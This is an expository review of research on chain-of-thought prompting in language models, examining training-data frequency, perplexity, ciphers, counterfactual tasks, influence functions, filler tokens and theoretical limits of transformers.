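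| Task | Accuracy, 2 demonstrations | Gap | Accuracy, 8 demonstrations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 points | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

Even the rare numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The last row doesn't fit the pattern, probably because converting decades to years only requires adding a zero. The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers must also be small when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, so its size is a poor guide to which task depends most on frequency.

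Small and round numbers are common in text and easy to multiply by, which probably explains part of the multiplication gap. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20%. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that a model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with common and rare numbers. However, people who know long multiplication also make fewer mistakes with familiar products. The gap is therefore good evidence that GPT-J did better with familiar numbers, but weaker evidence that it had no general method.

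### Predictable prompts

Whole prompts are harder to count in training data. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, searched the training text of Meta's OPT model for 108 prompts and found only 9 word for word. Instead of counting prompts, they used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

Suppose a model assigns the four words of the prompt "Is this review positive" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of the root, 4. On average, the model predicts the prompt as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the last word is "favourable" instead, with a probability of 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

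Gonen and colleagues collected roughly 100 to 180 prompts for each task, mostly by automatically paraphrasing hand-written ones. The table gives the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy for the largest OPT model and for Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. If predictable prompts work better, the values should be negative.

| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.81 | −0.44 |
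| Encyclopedia topics | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Emotions | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| Grammaticality | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.23 | −0.03 |

Most of the values are negative, but several are close to zero. Using the three prompts with the lowest perplexity instead of the hand-written ones improved results by only about 2 points on average, but lowered Bloom's accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points.

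Predictable prompts may also be clearer. On AG News, OPT scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The second wording makes it clear that the answer should be a label. In a translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better results, but an open quotation mark also signals that a single word should come next. Among prompts with quotation marks, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weaker for OPT, though still mostly significant.

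Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, did not confirm that prompts with lower perplexity produce higher accuracy. They wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one grammatical property at a time, so that "Do you find this movie review positive?" became "Did you find" or "Is this movie review found". They also replaced words with synonyms. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, lower perplexity had a significant rank correlation with higher accuracy in 6 and with lower accuracy in 9. The other 15 showed no significant correlation.

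Rare synonyms often did well too. OPT-IML 30B averaged 92.9% on IMDB when the prompt used "appraisal" and 88.8% when it used "review", even though its instruction tuning had mostly used "review" for such tasks.

Both teams tested OPT 30B on IMDB, but Gonen and colleagues found a significant correlation of +0.22 and Leidinger and colleagues found one of −0.37. The model and dataset were the same, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. If so, the correlation is not much use for choosing a prompt, because its sign depends on which prompts are tested.

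Perplexity may also be a poor stand-in for frequency. It is calculated from the average surprisal of the words in a text, where surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that surprisal matched word frequency less closely in larger models and after the early part of training. *Adam's Law* (2026) uses word frequency directly, recommending the paraphrase whose words are most common in any large body of text. Leidinger and colleagues' synonym results suggest that this won't work for every model and task. Wahle also found that rewording could improve results even after controlling for the prompt's similarity to the training data.

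Rare words can still cause errors. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammar, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about one kind of passive sentence fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with very rare ones. *FreqBLiMP* interprets such drops partly as the models' uncertainty about which constructions a rare word allows, so the drops don't show that the models had lost the grammatical rule.

### Common and rare ciphers

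In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared whole tasks. They expected training in autoregression, or predicting the next word, to affect models' performance even on tasks with a single correct answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tasks that were meant to be equally complex but not equally common. OpenAI has not published the models' training text, so the researchers estimated frequencies mainly from C4, a public collection of web text.

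The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the rest, because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The prompt named the shift and included an example.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because a method that works for shifts of 1 and 3 should also work for 2, where GPT-4 scored 2%. Accuracy doesn't perfectly match how often each shift appears in C4, since 13 is by far the most common there but had only the third-highest accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-4's training text differs from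 C4.

They also tested sorting, with a control for the possibility that reverse order is harder.

| Task | Mentions of the order in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words in alphabetical order | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

Reversing the order lowered scores only where the reversed task was rare, which is much better evidence for a frequency effect than the first two rows alone. Some of the other pairs lack this control. For example, GPT-4 scored 76% when joining the first letters of words and 3% when joining the second letters, but picking out a second letter may take an extra step.

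GPT-4 also decoded more accurately when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. With a shift of 13, it scored 51% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, under which P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). Suppose the coded letters are 20 times more probable given the right answer than given a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 100 times more likely as English. The wrong answer is then five times more probable overall. A model that could decode perfectly would give every wrong answer a probability of zero, so the likelihood of the sentence would not matter.

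Most of these tests used direct prompts, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the models were incapable of the rare tasks. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) used the same ciphers to study written steps. The number of steps depends on the size of the shift, while the frequency of a shift peaks at 1, 3 and 13, so the two effects are easy to tell apart. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the study found the likelihood of the text still affected models that wrote out their steps.

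That 2024 paper repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including ciphers, sorting and acronyms, but many scores were near 100%, which could hide a difference. When every word in a sorting list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it again did substantially better with alphabetical order than with reverse order. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the latter.

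The effect of answer probability on accuracy shrank less. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but its range was no narrower. Training for reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement on rare tasks, although o1-preview may differ from GPT-4 in other ways. The model dates from September 2024, so these figures do not describe current systems.

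### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the task but changed one of its usual conditions. For example, they tested addition in base 9, where 14 + 17 is 32 instead of 31. A model with a general method of adding and carrying should get both sums right. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition. The last column shows results with demonstrations that included written steps.

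| Base | Direct | "Let's think step by step" | Step by step, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Given a number in base 9, GPT-4 could name the next one 90% of the time, so it could mostly interpret the base. Familiarity explains its results across bases better than difficulty does. GPT-4 did much better in base 8, which is common in computing, than in base 9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 might be slightly harder than base 10, since its sums have more digits on average, but by that argument base 8 should be harder still.

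Demonstrations closed most of the gap between base 9 and base 10, so GPT-4 could apply the unfamiliar rule once it had seen enough worked examples. This fits the teaching account and is consistent with Gemini-Pro's large gains from clean base-9 demonstrations. The trigger phrase alone added only 15 points and left base-9 accuracy 60 points below base-10 accuracy.

The same pattern appeared in other tasks. When GPT-4 worked step by step to judge whether chess openings were legal, it scored 87.8% with the normal starting position and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped. The second score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though GPT-4 could say where the swapped pieces stood.

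A task in which models named a note from a well-known melody is harder to interpret. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64.3% in the usual key to 44.9% in other keys. But a musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, so the unfamiliar version may be harder in itself because it requires an extra step.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist. GPT-4 usually scored above chance under changed rules, and models that did well on the normal version of a task also tended to do well on the altered version. Both findings suggest that the models have some transferable ability, though it works much less reliably under unfamiliar conditions.

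### Tracing answers to training documents

Frequency counts do not show which documents a model's answer depends on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated this for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The exact method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the probability of its answer changed, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. They used influence functions instead, which approximate the effect as

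influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of its answer, L is the training loss on document x, and H is the curvature of the overall training loss around the current parameters. Roughly, a document has a large positive influence if training on it moves the parameters so that the answer becomes more probable.

Ruis and colleagues had two models each answer 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, with the steps written out. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer. For the smaller model, the correct answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, it appeared for 30% of the factual questions and none of the maths questions.

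For some of the maths questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained answers to the steps, but those documents had little influence. A document that influenced one maths question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the top documents often gave the formula or a program that calculated it.

This counts against the idea that the models were retrieving stored answers, but it is weaker evidence against the imitation account, which needs only similar worked solutions in the training data. Ruis and colleagues judged that most of the shared influence came from the procedure and some from the way the steps were laid out. Control questions that looked like the maths questions but needed no reasoning mostly lacked the pattern, so surface resemblance is unlikely to be the main cause. The researchers also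 chose easy maths, using types of question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

The result is compatible with Razeghi and colleagues' findings, because a model can learn a procedure from many documents and still carry it out less reliably on rare numbers.

Ruis and colleagues did not study fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change how a model uses its prompt, as the small effect of corrupted demonstrations on Flan-PaLM suggests. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that hard maths problems and easy coding problems improved reasoning across both subjects. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) used influence scores to discard less useful chain-of-thought examples before fine-tuning. Within one family of models, this gave better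 maths results than selecting examples by perplexity.

The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues concede that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Search tools such as OLMoTrace, which *Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes as retrieving training evidence at web scale, can cover far more text, but a passage that matches an answer may not have influenced it. Researchers who train a model from scratch can choose its training data and test what happens when they leave something out.

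## Models trained from scratch, and proofs about intermediate steps

Writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, so it is not obvious why it should improve an answer. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that it helps because most training documents cover only a few closely related things. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital and an article on Paris describes its climate, but few documents directly connect France with the climate of its capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital may therefore do better if it first writes "Paris", because each step then resembles text it has seen.

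### A chain of three variables

Suppose a model learns about overnight rain (A), wet roads (B) and slow traffic (C) from short records. Each record mentions only two neighbouring variables, either A and B or B and C. It rains on half of all nights. Roads are wet after 90% of rainy nights and 10% of dry ones, and traffic is slow on 80% of days with wet roads and 20% of days with dry roads. Rain affects traffic only through the roads, so the chance of slow traffic after rain is

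P(C | A) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) + P(C | not B) × P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

No record mentions rain and traffic together. A model that answers directly can do little better than give the overall rate of slow traffic, which is 50%. If it first writes whether the roads are wet, it can use two relationships it has learned well. Over many attempts, it will write "wet" 90% of the time and "dry" 10%, and its average estimate will be 74%.

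Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps still help when the model has learned each link imperfectly. Their theorem covers chains of any length in which only neighbours appear together, and a model whose training pulls its estimates towards an even split. Suppose each learned probability is a weighted average, with nine-tenths of the weight on the true probability and one-tenth on 50%. The model then learns the 90% as 86%, the 80% as 77% and the 20% as 23%. Its estimate through B is 0.77 × 0.86 + 0.23 × 0.14 = 0.69, which is 5 points too low, while the direct estimate of 50% is 24 points too low.

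They then trained small models from scratch on records from ten networks of 100 variables, each with the value 0 or 1. Each record listed entries such as "X42=1" from one neighbourhood of a network. In each network, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together in a record. They tested how well the models estimated one variable in such a pair from the other.

The estimates were better when the model first wrote the values of the variables that link the pair. They were about as good when the model chose its own intermediate variables, but writing irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate steps helped little when each training record covered almost the whole network. When the records grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model learned no reliable links to chain together. Direct estimates were almost perfect for pairs that did appear together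 in local records.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between word counts and accuracy, because the researchers changed the training data and kept the networks the same. The result also makes imitation and reasoning harder to tell apart, since the model only continued lists in the style of its training records, yet gave accurate estimates for pairs it had never seen together.

Prystawski and colleagues consider the result most relevant to zero-shot prompts, because their models saw no worked examples at test time. Their networks also contain no abstract rules. The account fits questions that join two separate facts better than arithmetic problems, where all the numbers are in the question and the difficulty is the calculation.

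### Two operations on APPLE

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles that mainly used two operations. The first moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model had to apply two operations in order, writing the result of the first before giving the answer.

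| Operations | Middle step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, then alphabet | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Alphabet, then position | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Position, then alphabet | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Position, then position | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The models got the steps and the answer right every time on combinations that had appeared in training. The next table shows their results for combinations absent from training.

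| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Middle step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three | Alphabet, then alphabet | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three | Position, then position | 100% | 0.01% |
| Alphabet, then position | Position, then alphabet | 0% | 100% |
| Position, then alphabet | Alphabet, then position | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model correctly turned APPLE into NCCYR but then applied the position shift, as it always had after an alphabet shift in training. In the last two rows, it applied the two shifts in the order used in training. Either order gives the same result, so the final answer was right even though the intermediate step was wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

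The results show that right steps and right answers do not always occur together. But the training data put little pressure on the models to learn the general rule. In the first row, every training example that began with an alphabet shift continued with a position shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction in those examples without making a mistake. In the last two rows, it could ignore both instructions. With dozens of operations in many combinations, such shortcuts would fail more often during training, and learning what each instruction means would reduce errors more.

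Accuracy was 0% when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training. This is unsurprising, because a solver presumably has no way to determine what an operation's label means without having seen the operation.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the failures by fine-tuning the models on some of the unseen data. A share of about 0.00015 was enough for the models to generalise quickly to the new combinations. For four-letter strings, that would be about 69 of the 456,976 possible strings. So few examples are unlikely to have taught a model to shift letters from scratch. The model could probably already perform both operations and needed to learn only that they could occur in this combination.

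The tests with different string lengths are better evidence for imitation. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had four. Yet both operations work the same way at any length, and the models had seen the instructions before.

### Noise in the puzzle and a limit on the error

To test whether the models could cope with changes of format, Zhao and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the query. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and insertions lowered it the most. Noise had a large effect when it was in the letters or the operations, and a smaller one elsewhere in the prompt.

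Much of this noise changes the problem as well as how it is written. If APPLE loses its first P and becomes APLE, an alphabet shift should give NCYR instead of NCCYR. If a random token replaces the name of an operation, the prompt no longer specifies what to do. Even a perfect solver would lose marks if the expected answer stayed the same. Only the noise in the other tokens resembles the layout changes that Sclar and colleagues studied, and the models handled that noise best.

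The paper supports its account with a theorem about the expected loss, a measure of error, on test problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

Here B is the largest possible loss on one problem. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose B is 1, the training loss is 0, Δ is 0.2 and the training set is very large. The test loss is then at most 0.4 and could be 0.

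An upper limit on the loss cannot show that accuracy must fall. A pocket calculator, for example, makes no more mistakes on unfamiliar numbers than on familiar ones, and it satisfies the inequality for every value of Δ. The limit is also uninformative about the main experiment, where the new combinations do not overlap with the training combinations. Δ is therefore 1, and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore does not predict the failures on new combinations, which are an experimental finding.

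### From letter puzzles to open problems

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that applying a fixed list of operations is computation rather than reasoning. He argues that reasoning involves choosing between approaches and sometimes changing direction, which reasoning models often mark with words such as "wait", and that the letter puzzles allow neither. He also argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. He adds that the paper neither defines real reasoning nor compares the models with people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

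The objection about size is weaker now, because the current version of the paper includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and reports similar trends in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. But these two larger models gave random answers to the puzzle before fine-tuning, so they had to learn it from the same kind of narrow data and could have learned the same shortcuts. Their results show that a large model can also learn a narrow habit from narrow training, but not that its ordinary reasoning is such a habit.

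The distinction between computation and reasoning is less convincing as a defence of the models. A mathematician who chooses the right approach still has to carry it out, and one who could not combine two familiar operations in a new way would make little progress.

Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that chains of thought fail beyond familiar patterns. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist. The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the system had no finished proof to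 copy.

One could defend Zhao and colleagues' claim by arguing that the proof recombines techniques from the mathematical literature and is therefore close to the training data. But that defence would make the claim almost impossible to test on large models, because any success could be called familiar after the fact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how far a test question is from a commercial model's undisclosed training data. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that models trained on a few combinations of operations may reproduce those combinations instead of applying the rule behind them.

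The Lean certificate covers only the finished proof. It does not show whether the text the system wrote while searching for the proof was valid, or whether such text needs to be meaningful to be useful.

### Dots in place of steps

The simplest way to test whether the content of the steps matters is to replace them with meaningless text. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help LaMDA, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model can learn to use dots.

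In the main task, the model receives a list of numbers and decides whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify because their first digits add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do their second digits (0 + 3 + 7). A list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs.

Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer models with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, the model that answered immediately scored 66%, which they describe as near random, while the model with dots before its answer scored 100%. The model that answered immediately had five times as many passes through the training data, so too little training is unlikely to explain its lower score.

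The dots help because a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes at every position in the text. One dot's position can hold the sum of one pair while the next layer searches for a third number that completes it. The internal vectors at these positions differ even though the dots themselves are identical. When the researchers retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots, accuracy rose with the number of dots, which suggests that these positions held useful results.

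Models did not easily learn to use the dots. Half of the training examples contained written sums of pairs instead of dots, in a form the model could calculate in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on slightly longer lists was about 71%, the same as without dots. The dots also did not help when they replaced the written sums with steps that depended on one another. Ordinary text contains mostly dependent steps, so they thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from dots.

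Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%, though the gains on some other tasks were only a few points. Wei and colleagues' negative result therefore holds for LaMDA but not for every language model. At least part of the benefit of a chain of thought can come from having more positions at which to calculate.

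### Search traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested intermediate steps that, unlike dots, have a meaning but belong to a different problem. The team, which included the three researchers behind the Blocksworld study, trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the number still needed to reach the goal. Each entry in the written trace gives a cell, its g and h values, and whether the algorithm has just added the cell to the list or finished with it, so a program can check every entry.

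One group of models trained on correct traces. A second group trained on mazes that each had their own correct path but the search trace of another maze. The table shows the share of 1,000 new mazes that the models solved. "Caves" are open grids with loops, which neither training set included.

| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Loop-free mazes solved | Caves solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
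| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 95.4% |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they did slightly better than models trained on correct traces on loop-free mazes and much better on caves. Further training the loop-free models with reinforcement learning raised accuracy on loop-free mazes to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and 99.5% for the one trained on swapped traces.

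The swapped traces most likely worked like the dots, by giving the model thousands of extra positions at which to calculate. A swapped trace carries no information about its maze, so a model that has learned the data well will write a trace unrelated to the problem. A control with equally long rows of dots would test this explanation directly. Training on swapped traces also doesn't reward the model for relying on its trace, while a model trained on correct traces may carry mistakes from its trace into its path. This could explain why swapped traces did so well on unfamiliar mazes, where mistakes are more likely.

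Consistency among the traces seems to matter. Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only a small share of them, and recovered as the share approached 100%. When swapped and unswapped traces are mixed, the model cannot learn during training whether a given trace is worth using. This fits the experiments on corrupted demonstrations, where the effect of errors seemed to depend on whether they were consistent.

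Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that correct traces and correct solutions are only loosely connected, even in models trained on correct traces. But in their own results the connection looks close on familiar mazes. When the model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path, its trace was fully valid 97.7% of the time, even though a single bad entry in a trace of a thousand or more tokens would fail the check. The connection weakened on harder problems. In a separate test of length, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

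Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the steps, also weakened the connection between valid traces and correct answers. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Prystawski and colleagues, whose models gained nothing from irrelevant steps, but the tasks differ. The prompt fully describes a maze, so extra calculation can solve it. In the networks that Prystawski and colleagues used, the model had never seen how two variables were related and had to work it out from the variables between them. Their models had also not been trained to use irrelevant steps for calculation.

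### Calculations that one pass cannot do

A written number can pass a result on to the next round of calculation, but a dot cannot, because a dot is the same token whatever the model has just calculated. Theorists have used this difference to prove what intermediate steps add.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence, however long the input is. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of moves, each of which rearranges all five cups. The ball's position after each move depends on its position before. Someone who writes down the position each time can handle a list of any length, but a model that must answer in one pass runs out of layers when the list is long enough.

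Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a chain of a thousand tokens allows a thousand passes in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
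| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at best, but not whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Proportional to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including following the cups |
| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a very short chain adds little. The last two rows follow from a construction in which a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token per step. The claims about what transformers cannot do depend on standard conjectures that certain classes of problems are different.

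Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved results of the same kind for specific tasks. They used circuit theory to show that transformers fail on arithmetic and linear equations when they answer directly, and constructed transformers that succeed using intermediate steps. They also covered dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems. According to a summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that intermediate steps let a transformer with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require many more layers.

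Pfau and colleagues point out that even with a polynomial number of dots, a transformer is still limited to TC⁰, because it can process all the dots at once. Dots may help it solve more problems within that class, such as finding three matching numbers, but they do not let it follow the cups through an arbitrarily long list.

These proofs require the steps to carry intermediate results, but not to be good English, so a private code would work as well as a clear explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) generalizes this idea, proposing that researchers treat reasoning tokens as the stored state of a calculation rather than as an account of it. The proofs therefore explain why writing steps can matter, but not why "Let's think step by step" should work better than another phrase that leads to equally useful steps.

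The proofs also show only that suitable parameters exist, under some idealised assumptions about the network, and not that training will find them. Their limits apply to inputs that grow without end, but school word problems are short, so a large enough model could in principle solve every problem in GSM8K in one pass. The proofs are consistent with the finding that intermediate steps help most with calculation, but they cannot predict the size of the gain on any particular test.

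### Distances between equivalent prompts

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) analyzes the effects of wording and layout theoretically, treating a language model as a mathematical function. At any layer, the model represents the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. Two prompts with the same meaning give two vectors, h₀ and h₁, and the paper estimates how much the difference between these vectors can change the probability π of the correct next token.

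They use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line. It gives

log π(h₁) − log π(h₀) ≈ ∇log π(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀),

where ∇log π is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the vector changes. By a standard inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the vectors. If the gradient has length 0.02 and the vectors are 70 apart, the limit is 1.4. Since e to the power of 1.4 is about 4, a token with a probability of 20% under one prompt could have anything from 5% to 80% under the other.

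The distance of 70 is realistic, although the gradient is invented. Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

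The account helps explain some earlier findings. Typing errors produced larger distances than changes to spacing and punctuation, and paraphrases produced the smallest. A typing error can break a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt intact. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of sensitivity.

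But this is again an upper limit, so a large value permits sensitivity without implying it. The limit is also approximate, because it uses a straight-line estimate that is reliable for small distances but can leave out a large part when the vectors are 70 apart. Vectors in a transformer also tend to get longer in later layers, so some of the growing distance may reflect their length rather than a growing difference in how the model represents the prompts. Liu and Chu corrected for length in the image classifier but defined the distance between prompts by plain subtraction.

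They tried to show that the distance causes the sensitivity by forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and the outputs then became more alike. That result is close to unavoidable, because making the internal vectors identical removes much of the information that could make the outputs differ.

Liu and Chu also found that, in all but two of the models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the correct token's score than the choice of question did. This is not necessarily alarming, because a template can determine whether the model is about to write an answer letter at all. The measure is the probability of a single token, much like the likelihood scoring that Hua and colleagues found to exaggerate sensitivity. The analysis therefore applies to a model's next token, not to an answer that follows hundreds of written steps, during which the template's effect could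 grow or fade. Liu and Chu plan to extend it to longer outputs.

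## Tests on reasoning models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how a model can learn to write long chains of thought unasked. To train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, the company put every question into one template that asked for a reasoning process and then an answer. The model wrote 16 replies to each question, and a program rewarded correct answers and the right layout. Each reply then got an advantage score,

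A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right answer therefore scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely. No part of the reward depended on the reasoning steps. During training, the replies grew much longer, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

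Asking a reasoning model for steps will probably add little, because the model has already learned to write them. A prompt that prescribes or demonstrates a method may conflict with the one that training reinforced because it worked.

### Asking for steps that the model already writes

Meincke and colleagues tested the first of these in June 2025 on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times per prompt. One prompt added "Think step by step." Another told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking. The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the step-by-step prompt replaced the direct one.

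| Model | Kind | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ordinary | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | ordinary | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini | reasoning | +3.1 | no notable change |
| o3-mini | reasoning | +2.9 | no notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | reasoning | −3.3 | −13.1 |

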